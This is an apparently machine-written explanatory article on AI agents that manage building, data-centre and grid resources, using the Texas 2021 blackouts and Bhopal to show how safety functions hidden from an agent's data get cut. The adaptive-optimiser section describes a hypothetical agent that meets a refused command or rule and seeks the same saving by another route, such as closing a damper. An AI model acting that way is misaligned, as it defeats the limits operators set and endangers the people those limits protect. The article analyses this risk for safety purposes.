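# Keeping AI agents that manage infrastructure away from life-safety resources

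## What infrastructure agents control and how safety is normally kept separate

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that can reallocate power, ventilation, cooling or computing in a building, data centre or electricity grid. Some are learned controllers, which are programs trained on a plant's operating records. Others use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Operators install them to save energy or to fit more work into a limited supply. A few of the resources these agents can control also keep people safe. For example, ventilation can keep an infection inside one hospital room, and a small server can carry a patient's alarm to a nurse. Keeping an agent off such a resource is fairly simple if somebody has labelled it, but sometimes nobody has.

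### Running a process and making it safe

Most automatic control works as a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator makes the correction by turning a valve or speeding up a fan, and the sensor then measures the new temperature. In a large building, these loops run through a building management system, software that gathers the readings and sends out the commands. Each reading or command is called a "point", and a large building has tens of thousands of them, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). An agent that manages cooling or ventilation is usually added on top of this system. It changes setpoints, and the existing controllers calculate the corrections needed to reach them.

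The loop that runs a process is normally separate from whatever makes the process safe. In a steam boiler, for example, a controller holds the pressure near a setpoint by adjusting the burner. A second pressure sensor, with its own wiring, logic and fuel valve, shuts the burner off at a fixed limit. This second arrangement is called a safety instrumented system, meaning separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. The separation matters if the controller's sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller then keeps firing the burner harder, and a cut-off wired to the same sensor would get the same false reading. An independent safety layer is any protection that still works when the controller and the other protections have failed. Another example is a spring-loaded relief valve on the boiler, which needs neither electricity nor software.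 In buildings, a fire alarm panel can typically stop the fans whatever the building management system has commanded.

All this assumes that an engineer has thought of the danger. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as too much pressure in a boiler or infectious air drifting into a corridor. A safety function is something a system does to prevent or limit harm to people. The fuel cut-off and a fan that keeps an isolation room below corridor pressure both perform safety functions. Unlike the cut-off, which has no other purpose, the fan looks like any other fan in the data.

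In safety engineering, a demand is an event that requires a safety layer to act, such as boiler pressure reaching the limit at which the cut-off must work. This is unrelated to electricity demand or to "demand response", the power industry's term for customers cutting their consumption on request. Years can pass between demands, so a safety layer can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out.

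Margin is capacity beyond what normal operation needs. A second chiller that idles all summer may be waste, or it may be needed to hold the temperature when the first one fails, and no one can tell which from a record of ordinary days.

A protected resource is one that the agent may not reduce, move or interrupt. Someone has to write the permissions that protect it. This is a problem for a hidden safety function, which depends on a resource whose role is missing from the agent's data, objective and constraints. That resource is unprotected because the people who set up the agent didn't know what it was for.

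### Learned controllers for cooling and ventilation

The best-known controller of this kind ran the cooling in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how cloud software took a snapshot of the cooling plant every five minutes from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use and temperature. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met its constraints and sent it to the site, where a local control system checked the commands before any equipment moved. Energy per unit of cooling was about 12 percent below the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent below it nine months later.

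An earlier version, from 2016, only gave advice. The operators found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the software could act by itself. Operators of any tool that gives good advice many times a day are probably tempted to ask the same.

Savings figures for this technique deserve some caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 percent cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper also cites a controller that achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. That controller used offline reinforcement learning, so it learned from records of past operation instead of experimenting on the live plant. Even a 14 percent saving is a lot of money at a large site.

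A learned controller can typically change temperatures, flow rates, fan speeds and the number of machines running. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as vendors, and Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008. Smolaks knew of no product that reconfigured electrical and mechanical equipment fully automatically.

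Data-centre operators remain wary of letting AI control equipment. In the spring of 2026, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked owners and operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI. Of the 613 who answered, 71 percent would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31 percent would let it set parameters such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 percent a year earlier, and 16 percent would let it change equipment configurations automatically, up from 14 percent. Because respondents said what they would permit, these figures are a poor guide to how many sites already let AI control equipment, though they suggest that only a minority do.

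New entrants are still arriving. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that a trial due to start in July 2026 will test a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling to match. Outside data centres, R-Zero sells an AI layer that connects to a building's existing management system and looks for energy savings. Climate Control News reports that the company signed up 5.5 million square feet in about three months and that adoption has grown in sectors including healthcare.

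### Schedulers that move computing jobs

A scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines and sets when they run. It can save power by slowing a job, pausing it, or moving it to another site. Until recently, operators used schedulers mainly to keep expensive machines busy, but now they also use them to help the power grid.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested a scheduler called Emerald Conductor on 256 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The cluster drew 25 percent less power for three hours at times of peak load, as the local utilities wanted. The software could cap the power of individual chips, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips. A tag on each job set how much speed it could lose. "Flex 0" jobs could lose none, while the next three tiers could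 lose up to 10, 25 and 50 percent of their average throughput over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, every job stayed within the limits of its tier.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster response in a later London trial. A 130 kW cluster of 96 GPUs ran for five days while Britain's National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute sent it 22 requests, some without warning. In a replay of a real grid emergency, the cluster shed about 30 percent of its load within 40 seconds. The scheduler ranked jobs by the priorities already in the cluster's software. In a separate American test, the scheduler moved 10 percent of the live traffic for an AI model from a data centre in Virginia to one in Illinois.

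Most of the people who wrote up these trials work for Emerald AI, which makes the software, though utilities set the targets and took part. The results are good evidence that a scheduler can cut power on request and still meet its performance guarantees for high-priority jobs. Those guarantees depend on the tags, which record how much delay a user will tolerate but not who could get hurt if the job is late. In Phoenix, the experimenters assigned the tags, in consultation with industry partners, to workloads chosen for the test.

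Schedulers are the most widely deployed of the agents described here, measured by capacity. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* announced in March 2026 that the company had written 1 gigawatt of demand response into long-term contracts with American utilities. Google can deliver it by limiting or shifting machine-learning work. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* counts five such contracts and traces the method to an older Google program that matched computing to cleaner electricity. On most days, Google will cut less than the full gigawatt.

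There is also a commercial reason to expect more. In September 2026 Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA founded an alliance for data centres that adjust their power use to the state of the grid. The alliance wants faster grid connections for customers who make credible, verifiable commitments to be flexible (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers*). An operator who can label more of the load as flexible would have a stronger case for a faster connection.

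### Language-model agents that issue commands

A language model produces text. It becomes an infrastructure agent when the software around it turns some of that text into commands that, for instance, change a pump's speed or restart a server. This software, called the "harness", determines what information the agent gets, which tools it can use and what actions it can take.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, measured how an agent's accuracy changes with its harness, meaning the information and tools it can use. They defined five levels of access. At the lowest, the agent has only the written task. The next levels add manuals and specifications, then live and past readings, then the system's layout, physics and control logic, and finally a simulator in which the agent can try an action before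 choosing it. One agent worked through 240 tasks at every level, half in a simulated liquid-cooled data hall and half in a small simulated power grid. Full access was best in the grid. In the data hall, it gave an accuracy of 0.652 out of 1, compared with 0.715 when the agent started with less access and received more only after a failed self-check.

Those scores reflect many errors, although they come from simulations and many of the tasks required a diagnosis or forecast rather than a command. The order of the levels is more relevant to hidden safety functions. Suppose the fan that serves an isolation room appears in the harness only as "exhaust fan 12". The agent can then learn a lot about fan 12 from manuals, readings and an energy simulator, but it will learn nothing from them about infection.

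A language-model agent can control anything its tools give it access to, which can be much more than a cooling controller can. S&P Global (2026) describes three kinds of software that manage a data centre's building, electrical power and computing equipment. These systems used to work in isolation, but they are now converging because operators want faster decisions across all three. An agent connected to the combined system can make trade-offs between fans and servers, which none of the separate systems could do.

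Deployment is early but moving quickly. Donnellan and colleagues report that many data-centre operators went from discussing generative AI to first experimenting with it in 2026, and that some of the largest vendors of management software are adding language models to their products. Honeywell, which has equipment at more than 300,000 sites, introduced Forge Cognition in October. The platform's AI agents can coordinate actions across building systems in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists pilots at sites including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University in the United States. Honeywell's competitor Willow offers what Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) calls "supervised, autonomous action" in the buildings of large companies.

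Agents have gone further in cloud computing, if vendors' claims are accurate. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by NeuBird AI's president that the company's agent can find, build and roll out a security patch within seconds, subject to the customer's policies and approvals. These accounts of agents in buildings and clouds all rest on vendors' descriptions, and a product that is "live" at a site may still mostly make suggestions to a person.

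Information about electricity grids is less complete. Utilities already use AI to forecast load and weather, keep trees off power lines and run demand response, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to submit, within 60 days, a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations, which it presumably did not already have.

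### A hospital that must shed 150 kilowatts

The following invented case provides one set of figures for testing each kind of protection. A hospital building draws 1,150 kW, and an infrastructure agent has to bring it down to 1,000 kW, perhaps because the utility has asked for a reduction in demand on a hot afternoon. The agent can control both the building systems and the computing.

| Load | Draw (kW) | Role missing from the agent's data |
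|---|---|---|
| Computing | 400 | 1 kW relays patient alarms |
| Ventilation | 300 | 20 kW keeps an isolation room at negative pressure |
| Chillers | 250 | none |
| Lighting and sockets | 150 | none |
| Labelled life-safety loads | 50 | none |
| Total | 1,150 | 21 kW |

The labelled life-safety loads, such as exit signs and the fire alarm, are protected resources, and the agent leaves them alone. It has to find the 150 kW among the other loads, which total 1,100 kW.

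The isolation room houses a patient with an airborne infection. Its exhaust fans remove more air than the supply ducts bring in, which keeps the pressure lower than in the corridor, so air leaks inward through the gaps around the door. If the fans slow down enough, the leak can reverse and carry the infection out. The alarm relay is a small program on an ordinary server that passes warnings from bedside monitors to the nurses' phones. If it stops, the monitor still sounds in the room, but the patient may be the only person there to hear it.

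Both are safety functions, but the agent can't tell, because its data lists the 20 kW as ventilation and the 1 kW as computing. Together they are less than 2 percent of the load it may touch, so it could easily reach 1,000 kW without cutting them. But an equal percentage cut across the four unlabelled groups would also reach the target, and would take about 41 kW out of ventilation, twice what the isolation room uses. The total on the meter would be the same whichever fans slowed down. Both outcomes are equally good by every measure the agent has, so those measures give it no reason to spare the 21 kW.

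## Hidden safety functions and how they come to be cut

The isolation-room fans and the alarm relay in the hospital example are easy to recognise as safety functions once somebody has explained them. Other cases are harder, so the definition has to be more exact. Suppose an infrastructure agent can reduce, move or interrupt some resource. A safety function is hidden from that agent if both of these statements are true:

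1. Under some credible condition, losing the resource would stop the function from working, or weaken it enough for somebody to get hurt.
2. Nothing in the agent's data, objective or constraints records this.

A credible condition is one that a competent engineer would plan for, such as a heatwave or a failed pump. Without the word "credible", nearly every kilowatt in a building would count as safety-related, because someone can always invent a scenario in which it saves a life.

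The second statement lists three places because each one makes a difference. If the agent's data include what a fan is for, but its objective and constraints leave the fan out, the function isn't hidden. The agent may still cut it, but the mistake is in the goals people gave the agent. A bare rule such as "never run fan 12 below 80 percent" protects the fan even if the agent has no information about infection.

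A safety function is hidden from a particular agent when that agent's information leaves it out, even if other people know about it. The nurses on a ward know what the isolation room is for, and the ventilation engineer may have written it on a drawing years ago, but an agent working from a list of fans and their power draw doesn't have that information.

### What the definition leaves out

Labelling a life-safety load, such as the hospital's exit signs, adds it to the agent's constraints, so it is not hidden. Laws and building codes require many of these labels. But a label usually covers one piece of equipment, while a safety function may depend on several. If a hospital labels its fire alarm panel but forgets the network switch that carries the panel's signal to the fire brigade, the signal is still a hidden safety function even though the panel is protected.

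Redundancy alone doesn't make something a safety function either. If an agent parks one of an office building's two lifts at night, it saves some electricity and people wait longer. The parked lift would have a safety function if the fire brigade relied on it to bring out people who can't use the stairs.

Other safety functions are known but neglected. An exhaust fan with a worn belt may fail to hold an isolation room at negative pressure even though its purpose is well documented. The fan needs repair, and more information about its purpose would not help. The distinction between hidden and neglected functions matters because accident reports often describe both problems at once, and protections designed to reveal unknown dependencies do not help when somebody has decided to neglect a known one.

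### How a function stays out of the data

There are at least five ways for this to happen, and one function can be hidden in several of them.

| How the function is hidden | Example | How it appears in the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody registered it | Isolation-room exhaust | "Exhaust fan 12" |
| It is dormant until an emergency | A fan that clears smoke from a stairwell | A machine that is always off |
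| It shares a resource with ordinary work | The alarm relay on a general-purpose server | 1 kW of computing |
| It rests on margin | Hot water stored hotter than any tap needs | Wasted heat |
| It is in another organisation's system | A pumping station that supplies the hospital's water | Nothing, or an industrial customer of the grid |

Registration works well for the isolation-room fan but poorly for functions that depend on a safety margin, because there may be no separate object to register. For example, people wash at around 40 °C, but building engineers commonly store hot water at about 60 °C because *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in lukewarm water. An agent that has only the temperatures and user complaints could reasonably treat the difference as waste. The protection is a thermostat setting, and the same tank and heater also supply hot water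 for everyday use.

Such a cut can look harmless for a long time because a safety function may need more of a resource in an emergency than the building uses on an ordinary day. An agent can then reduce the supply to the ordinary level without any visible effect until the emergency comes. Suppose a ward's fans can move 10,000 cubic metres of air an hour, normally move 6,000, and would have to move 9,000 during an outbreak. If an agent removes the 4,000 of unused capacity, nothing changes on an ordinary day, but the ward will be 3,000 cubic metres an hour short in an outbreak.

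Safety functions in another organisation's system are even harder to find, because inspecting one's own system does not reveal them. The clearest example comes from the electricity grid.

### Texas, February 2021

If power stations can't meet demand, the frequency of a grid's alternating current falls. Generators disconnect themselves when it falls too far, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid within minutes. To prevent that, operators order utilities to disconnect some of their customers, which is called load shedding. The agent in the hospital example has to do something similar on a much smaller scale.

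The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had to cut power to customers during a winter storm in February 2021. The official investigation is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Generators kept failing, and at one point about 17,000 MW more generation was nine minutes from disconnecting. By that evening, operators had shed 20,000 MW. The cuts lasted nearly three days. Together with smaller cuts in two neighbouring grids, they came to 23,418 MW, the largest controlled load shed in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to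 the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to shed load. The problem was that they cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations. Much of the electricity in Texas comes from burning natural gas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that deliver the gas often run on electricity. Cutting their power reduces the gas supply, so power stations produce less and the operators have to cut more. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, call this a reinforcing feedback loop. It arose partly from a switch to electric compressors. Compressors used to burn some of the gas they moved, but after Texas deregulated its electricity market in the early 2000s, wholesale power became cheap enough to make electric ones attractive.

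Utilities try to spare customers for whom a power cut would be dangerous. They keep a list of "critical" loads, which customers join by filling in a form. On the eve of the storm, Oncor, one of the state's largest utilities, had 35 gas facilities on its list, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). Oncor added 168 more by the end of the week. An Oncor director quoted in Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* said the full number later turned out to be 795. Oncor was not unusual. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had neither critical status nor any other protection from load shedding.

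The gas facilities went unregistered for mundane reasons. Executives of large gas companies told state legislators that they hadn't known about the form. Others knew about it but took "critical" to mean something narrower. One version of the form, from the state's gas regulator, excluded "field services", a term that usually covers gas producers. Some sites weren't critical until other sites froze, so even a diligent company might have left them off. ERCOT told utilities how much to cut but let them choose the circuits, and FERC and NERC say this is why it did not foresee the effect on gas. Oncor's chief executive, whose company did control the circuits, testified that he had no idea where power stations bought their gas. The gas facilities were therefore unregistered, part of another industry's system and, in some cases, dormant.

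Some sites were marked as available for power cuts even though power stations relied on them for fuel. University of Texas researchers found 67 electricity meters in the power stations' fuel supply chain that were enrolled in one of ERCOT's emergency demand-response programmes, according to UT News' *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact*. At least five belonged to sites that their owners later declared critical gas infrastructure. FERC and NERC describe a gas producer that had enrolled what it called its "high-electric demand, low-production facilities" in a similar programme. This made sense for the producer, since those sites used a lot of power to deliver little gas. Flexibility tags on computing jobs have the same weakness, since they can mark a job as interruptible even when a safety function depends on it.

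#### How much difference it made

The evidence is too weak to conclude that missing paperwork caused the Texas blackouts, although the chairman of a council that coordinated gas and electricity companies told legislators that there would have been only "minor disruptions" if the gas supply had stayed on.

FERC and NERC attribute 58 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing and other effects of the weather, including wells that companies shut in advance to protect them and icy roads that kept crews away. They attribute 23.5 percent (21.5 percent in another passage of their report) to loss of electricity, whether from power lines brought down by the storm or from deliberate cuts (load shedding). The investigators say the exact effect of load shedding is unknown, because both kinds of outage happened at the same time and nobody had a full list of the gas sites.

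The timing also counts against a large effect. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble with their fuel supply, 60 percent had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before any load shedding began. If the cuts had been the main cause, the share of lost gas production due to power loss should have jumped once they started. It was 18.1 percent on the 24-hour "gas day" that began on the morning of 14 February, and 21.6 percent on 17 February, when production was lowest. (The earlier gas day ran until 9 a.m. on the 15th, so it includes several hours of load shedding, and the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

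Problems with gas supply caused 27.3 percent of all generator failures and reductions across the three grids. If loss of electricity caused 23.5 percent of those problems, it would explain about 6 percent of the total, and deliberate cuts would explain only part of that. This crude estimate assumes that failures were proportional to lost gas, which is doubtful. It also averages over nearly two weeks, although a failure in the first hours of 15 February, when the grid was close to collapse, did more damage than one three days later.

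Hartley and colleagues put more weight on the power cuts. In the 12 hours after the emergency order, another 12,368 MW of gas-fired capacity went out of service. They also calculated that gas in storage should have been enough to replace the lost production, even when the loss was greatest. Since that gas apparently didn't reach the power stations, they suspect that storage sites and pipeline compressors had lost power, and they note that the three largest storage fields in Texas use electric compressors. FERC and NERC have more direct evidence, from 32 pipeline companies that gave them data. All 32 had backup power at their major facilities, and load shedding affected very few pipeline sites. Hartley and colleagues had no daily records of storage withdrawals, so they inferred the power losses from how much gas storage should have been able to supply.

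They agree that no single cause explains the disaster, and that some load shedding would have been necessary even if no more power stations had failed after 14 February. Cutting power to gas sites probably made a severe shortage somewhat worse and somewhat longer, which is enough to establish the mechanism. With so many people freezing, even a small addition to the shortage could have killed people.

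Federal investigators had already identified this dependency after a smaller cold-weather emergency in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, when they named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production. Their report was public, but for ten years the lists used to choose which circuits to cut did not account for the link.

#### What changed

Senate Bill 3, a Texas law from June 2021, created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also told the electricity and gas regulators to write rules for designating critical gas facilities, and it limited the designation to facilities that are prepared to operate in bad weather. This limit makes sense because a frozen well can't produce gas even if it has power. Utilities must also practise load shedding in drills every summer and winter.

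FERC and NERC also recommended new reliability standards. Utilities would send gas companies the criteria for critical status and ask which of their sites qualify, instead of waiting for the companies to submit a form. Grid operators could no longer count on cutting power to critical gas sites under demand-response programmes, though other gas sites could still take part.

Each addition to the list shifts more of the next shortage onto everyone who isn't on it. In 2021, utilities had to keep power on for both the critical circuits and many of those reserved for automatic emergency shedding. That left too few circuits to rotate the outages as planned, and the same households had no power for days.

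### Bhopal, 1984

The chemical industry's worst accident happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The plant stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very poisonous liquid that boils at 39 °C. MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water. The heat speeds up the reaction, and pressure builds in a closed tank. Refrigeration slows the reaction, which gives people time to notice and act, but doesn't prevent it.

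Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarises Union Carbide's own investigation. The methyl isocyanate (MIC) tanks were supposed to be at about 0 °C. The plant shut down the refrigeration in June 1984, and the MIC was at roughly 15 to 20 °C until the accident in December. At the company's sister plant in West Virginia, it never exceeded 5 °C. Rediff's *How $37.68 a day could have saved Bhopal* treats the shutdown as a cost-cutting measure, and its title gives the reported saving on refrigerant.

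On the night of 2 December, between 450 and 900 kg of water got into a tank holding 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC). At 11 p.m. the pressure was higher than it had been 40 minutes earlier but still within the normal range, and the operator on the new shift was not concerned. By about 12:15 a.m. the gauge was off the scale. The safety valve opened and the gas drifted over the sleeping neighbourhoods around the plant. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, from Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, gives approximately 2,000 within a short period and calls the exact number uncertain. Many more people died or fell ill over the following years.

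The plant had many other protections. The account of one of the less obvious failures below comes from *Rethinking Bhopal*, by Kenneth Bloch, a process-safety specialist who reconstructed the accident.

| Protection | State on the night | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration of the tanks | Shut down | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| High-temperature alarm | Disconnected | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
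| Spare tank for contaminated MIC | Out of reach, because the pump that gave access to it had failed | Bloch |
| Scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas | On standby; a supervisor started its pumps after the gas was already escaping | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| Flare tower, which burns escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| Water curtain | Too small for such a release, and corroded | National Research Council |

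According to the operating manual, as Rediff quotes it, the tank's temperature alarm should have sounded at 11 °C. With the refrigeration off, the tank was always warmer than that, so the alarm would have sounded all day. Staff disconnected it and never reset it to a higher temperature. Stopping the refrigeration therefore removed both the cooling and the warning, though only the loss of cooling would be obvious to somebody looking for equipment to switch off. Bloch also finds that the refrigeration, the alarm's usefulness and the route to the spare tank all relied on one circulation pump, of a type whose seals rarely lasted a month.

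Bloch also disagrees about the date. He says the refrigeration failed on 19 October, when this pump leaked, and the plant carried on without it. The National Research Council gives a third version, in which the refrigeration equipment had been moved to another part of the plant. The date matters because a June shutdown would have been a deliberate saving, while an October one would have been a breakdown that nobody repaired. June seems better supported, because it comes from a company investigation that used the plant's records, and HSE also describes the refrigeration as decommissioned.

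#### How the water got in

Union Carbide's investigators proposed two ways the water could have entered the tank. Workers had been washing out some filter lines with water without inserting the metal plates that normally block off the rest of the pipework, so the water could have reached the tank if several valves leaked. Or someone could have connected a water supply to the tank's nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose. One of the investigators said in the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* that the company could not promptly interview the people involved. A year after the accident the question was still open, as the headline of Weisman (1985), *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, shows.

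Bloch rejects sabotage. He thinks a supervisor told a worker to flush a clogged valve with a hose, by then a routine job at the plant, and that a second valve, clogged in the same way, failed to keep the water out of the tank. One reason he gives is that, after three decades of investigating industrial accidents, he would expect a saboteur's colleagues to find out and report it. That is reasonable but not proof. Union Carbide had an obvious interest in blaming sabotage because it faced billions of dollars in lawsuits. HSE says only that the exact point where the water entered is uncertain.

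The argument about refrigeration holds however the water got in, because the tank it entered was warm. Union Carbide conceded in its report that a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and considerably extended the time available. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, quotes the passage. The Appeal campaigns for the survivors and is not neutral, but the company made the concession itself, against its own interest. It is unclear how many lives the extra time would have saved, since the scrubber was on standby and the flare was out of service.

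#### Was the function hidden?

By the definition above, the refrigeration was a known safety function to the people at the plant, not a hidden one, because the manual required it and specified the temperature. Somebody switched it off anyway, so a longer list of critical equipment would not have kept it running.

Other parts of the case are better examples of hidden safety functions. The plant stopped making MIC in October and put the scrubber on standby at the same time. Loss Prevention Bulletin observes that staff disabled protections without recognising that a hazard remained after production had ended. The scrubber looked like part of an idle production line, but the tanks still held over 80 tonnes of MIC. HSE similarly notes that the plant had not recognised the flare's critical role.

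An agent could easily be worse informed than the staff were. If it had the plant's energy use, production schedule and equipment list, but not the manual, it would find three things that looked like waste: a 30-ton refrigeration unit cooling a product that nobody was making any more, a scrubber with no gas to clean, and a nearly empty spare tank.

### From people to agents

People made all of these cuts without AI. The cases show that a cut can make sense to the person making it and still disable a safety function that person can't see. They can't be used to estimate how often this would happen under AI control. They aren't even a representative sample of cuts made by people, because investigators write reports about disasters and rarely about cuts that caused no harm.

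Agents may do better than people in some ways, since software can check a list of 795 gas sites before every cut without getting tired or losing the file. But it can also make far more cuts than a person can, and it may have fewer ways to find out that one was a mistake. In Texas, gas companies and the head of the state's utility commission kept calling Oncor's chief executive to say that they needed power back. His chief operating officer eventually said, "I'm just going to turn on the Permian and see what happens", and restored power to the state's main oil and gas region. An agent that relied only on meter data would not have received those calls.

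### Spare cooling that nobody has ever needed

A hard case for the definition is a hospital's backup chiller that has been on standby for ten years and has never had to take over.

The spare chiller supports a safety function if the two chillers cool the room with the alarm relay as well as offices. Losing both would then overheat the servers and stop the relay, and a chiller breakdown in hot weather is credible. If the chillers cool only offices, the spare is just redundancy. The safety function is hidden when the agent's data list the spare only as "chiller 2, idle".

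The ten years without a breakdown are weak evidence that the hospital can do without the spare chiller. If the first chiller breaks down at random, on average λ times a year, the chance of no breakdowns in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). For *T* = 10 and λ = 0.3, this chance is still 5 percent, so the record is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a chiller that breaks down about once every three years. To show in the same way that the spare is needed less than once in a thousand years, the hospital would need a record of about 3,000 years in which the spare was never used. Someone with the cooling drawings could find out in an afternoon which rooms depend on the spare.

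If there are three chillers and one can carry the whole load, removing either of the two spares still leaves a backup. An agent that assessed the spares one at a time would correctly find each dispensable, and could then remove both. The safety function requires at least one working spare, but it can be any of the machines, so a sensible rule would set a minimum number of spares rather than protect a particular chiller.

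Protecting almost every spare in a hospital would give up little of the agent's savings, because an idle chiller uses very little electricity and only has to be kept ready to start. The agent is more likely to eliminate a spare by putting it to use than by switching it off. If it schedules so much extra computing that both chillers are needed on a hot afternoon, the hospital no longer has a spare chiller, even though both machines work perfectly.

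The definition can't specify how unlikely an emergency must be before it stops being credible, so somebody has to decide that for each building. The risk of two chillers failing in the same heatwave might justify a third in a hospital but seem an absurd reason to install one in a shopping mall.

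## Adaptive optimisers: why they use up margin, and what agents have done

In Texas and at Bhopal, people decided what to cut. When a controller makes that decision, the outcome depends on how it chooses. An adaptive optimiser is a controller that searches for actions with better scores and changes its behaviour when it meets a limit. The score is the number the operator has told it to improve, such as a building's daily energy use. A limit can be a written rule, a refused command, or a fan that can't turn any slower.

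Suppose fan 12, which exhausts the isolation room, has been running too slowly, and an engineer adds a rule that no command may set it below 80 percent of full speed. Whether the rule solves the problem depends on what slowed the fan.

| What slowed the fan | Why this fan | What happens after the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A worn belt | Age and chance | The belt keeps slipping |
| A fixed night-time schedule | Somebody put it on the schedule | The fan runs at 80 percent and nothing else changes |
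| An adaptive optimiser | Slowing it improved the score | The agent looks for the lost saving elsewhere, perhaps by closing a damper in the same duct so that less cooled air leaves the building |
| A human attacker | Somebody would get hurt | The attacker looks for another way to hurt the same person |

Belts wear out on vital and useless fans alike, but an optimiser concentrates its cuts on whatever appears to matter least. Any accident rate that engineers have calculated by treating failures as chance events therefore no longer holds. An optimiser is easier to deter than an attacker, because it has no reason to slow fan 12 once doing so stops improving its score. However, it can do the same damage without first having to learn, as an attacker would, that the fan matters.

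### When the adapting happens

Some agents adapt only during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a score for each, and the training software adjusts it to favour actions that scored well. If the operator then installs the trained agent and never updates it, it behaves like a fixed program, always giving the same command for the same readings. It keeps any shortcut it learned in training but won't find new ones.

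Other agents keep adapting in operation because the operator retrains them on recent records. A controller trained on past data usually stays close to what the data contain, so if nobody has ever run the ward's fans below 90 percent, it will probably stop somewhere near 90. After a few months, the records contain many days at 90 percent on which nobody complained. The retrained controller, which the original tests did not cover, can then go a little lower, and the records of its operation can lead the next version to go lower still.

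A language-model agent can also adapt within a single task. It sends a command, reads the refusal, reasons about the cause and tries something else within a few minutes, without any change to the model. An engineer who reviews the building's performance once a week would find out only afterwards. The same agent may adapt in all these ways if its developer trained it by reinforcement learning and replaces it with a newer version every few months.

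### The margin argument

The case for expecting trouble is short enough to set out in full:

1. The agent picks the cheapest plan that meets its stated constraints.
2. A safety function depends on some resource, such as the airflow in a ward.
3. More of that resource always costs more, and no constraint mentions it.
4. The agent can reduce the resource without breaking a constraint or raising some other cost by more than it saves.

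The cheapest plan therefore reduces the resource to its lower bound *L*, the least that the equipment or software allows. Let *r* be the airflow and *x* everything else the agent controls. The agent minimises a cost *C*(*x*, *r*) subject to its constraints on *x* and to *r* ≥ *L*. If a plan has *r* > *L*, the agent can reduce *r* slightly, still meet every constraint and lower the cost, so that plan isn't the cheapest.

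The proof doesn't depend on the size of the saving or on what the safety function needs. A thorough enough search treats a resource that saves one watt the same way as one that saves a hundred kilowatts. If the safety function needs an airflow of at least *S*, people are safe when *L* happens to be above *S*, but whoever set *L* was probably thinking about the motor. Raising *L* to *S* would solve the problem for this one resource, although the agent would then run it right at the limit.

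An agent that has to shed a fixed amount of power has a slightly different objective, and the result is worse. It tries to minimise disruption, so it ranks loads by how much recorded disruption each kilowatt cut would cause. Slowing the office ventilation brings complaints about stuffiness, and pausing a computing job may break a promise to its user. Slowing the exhaust from an isolation room brings no complaints, at least not on the same day. The agent therefore counts no disruption from slowing the exhaust, and can be expected to cut it before the office ventilation.

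### A fifth less air in the hospital

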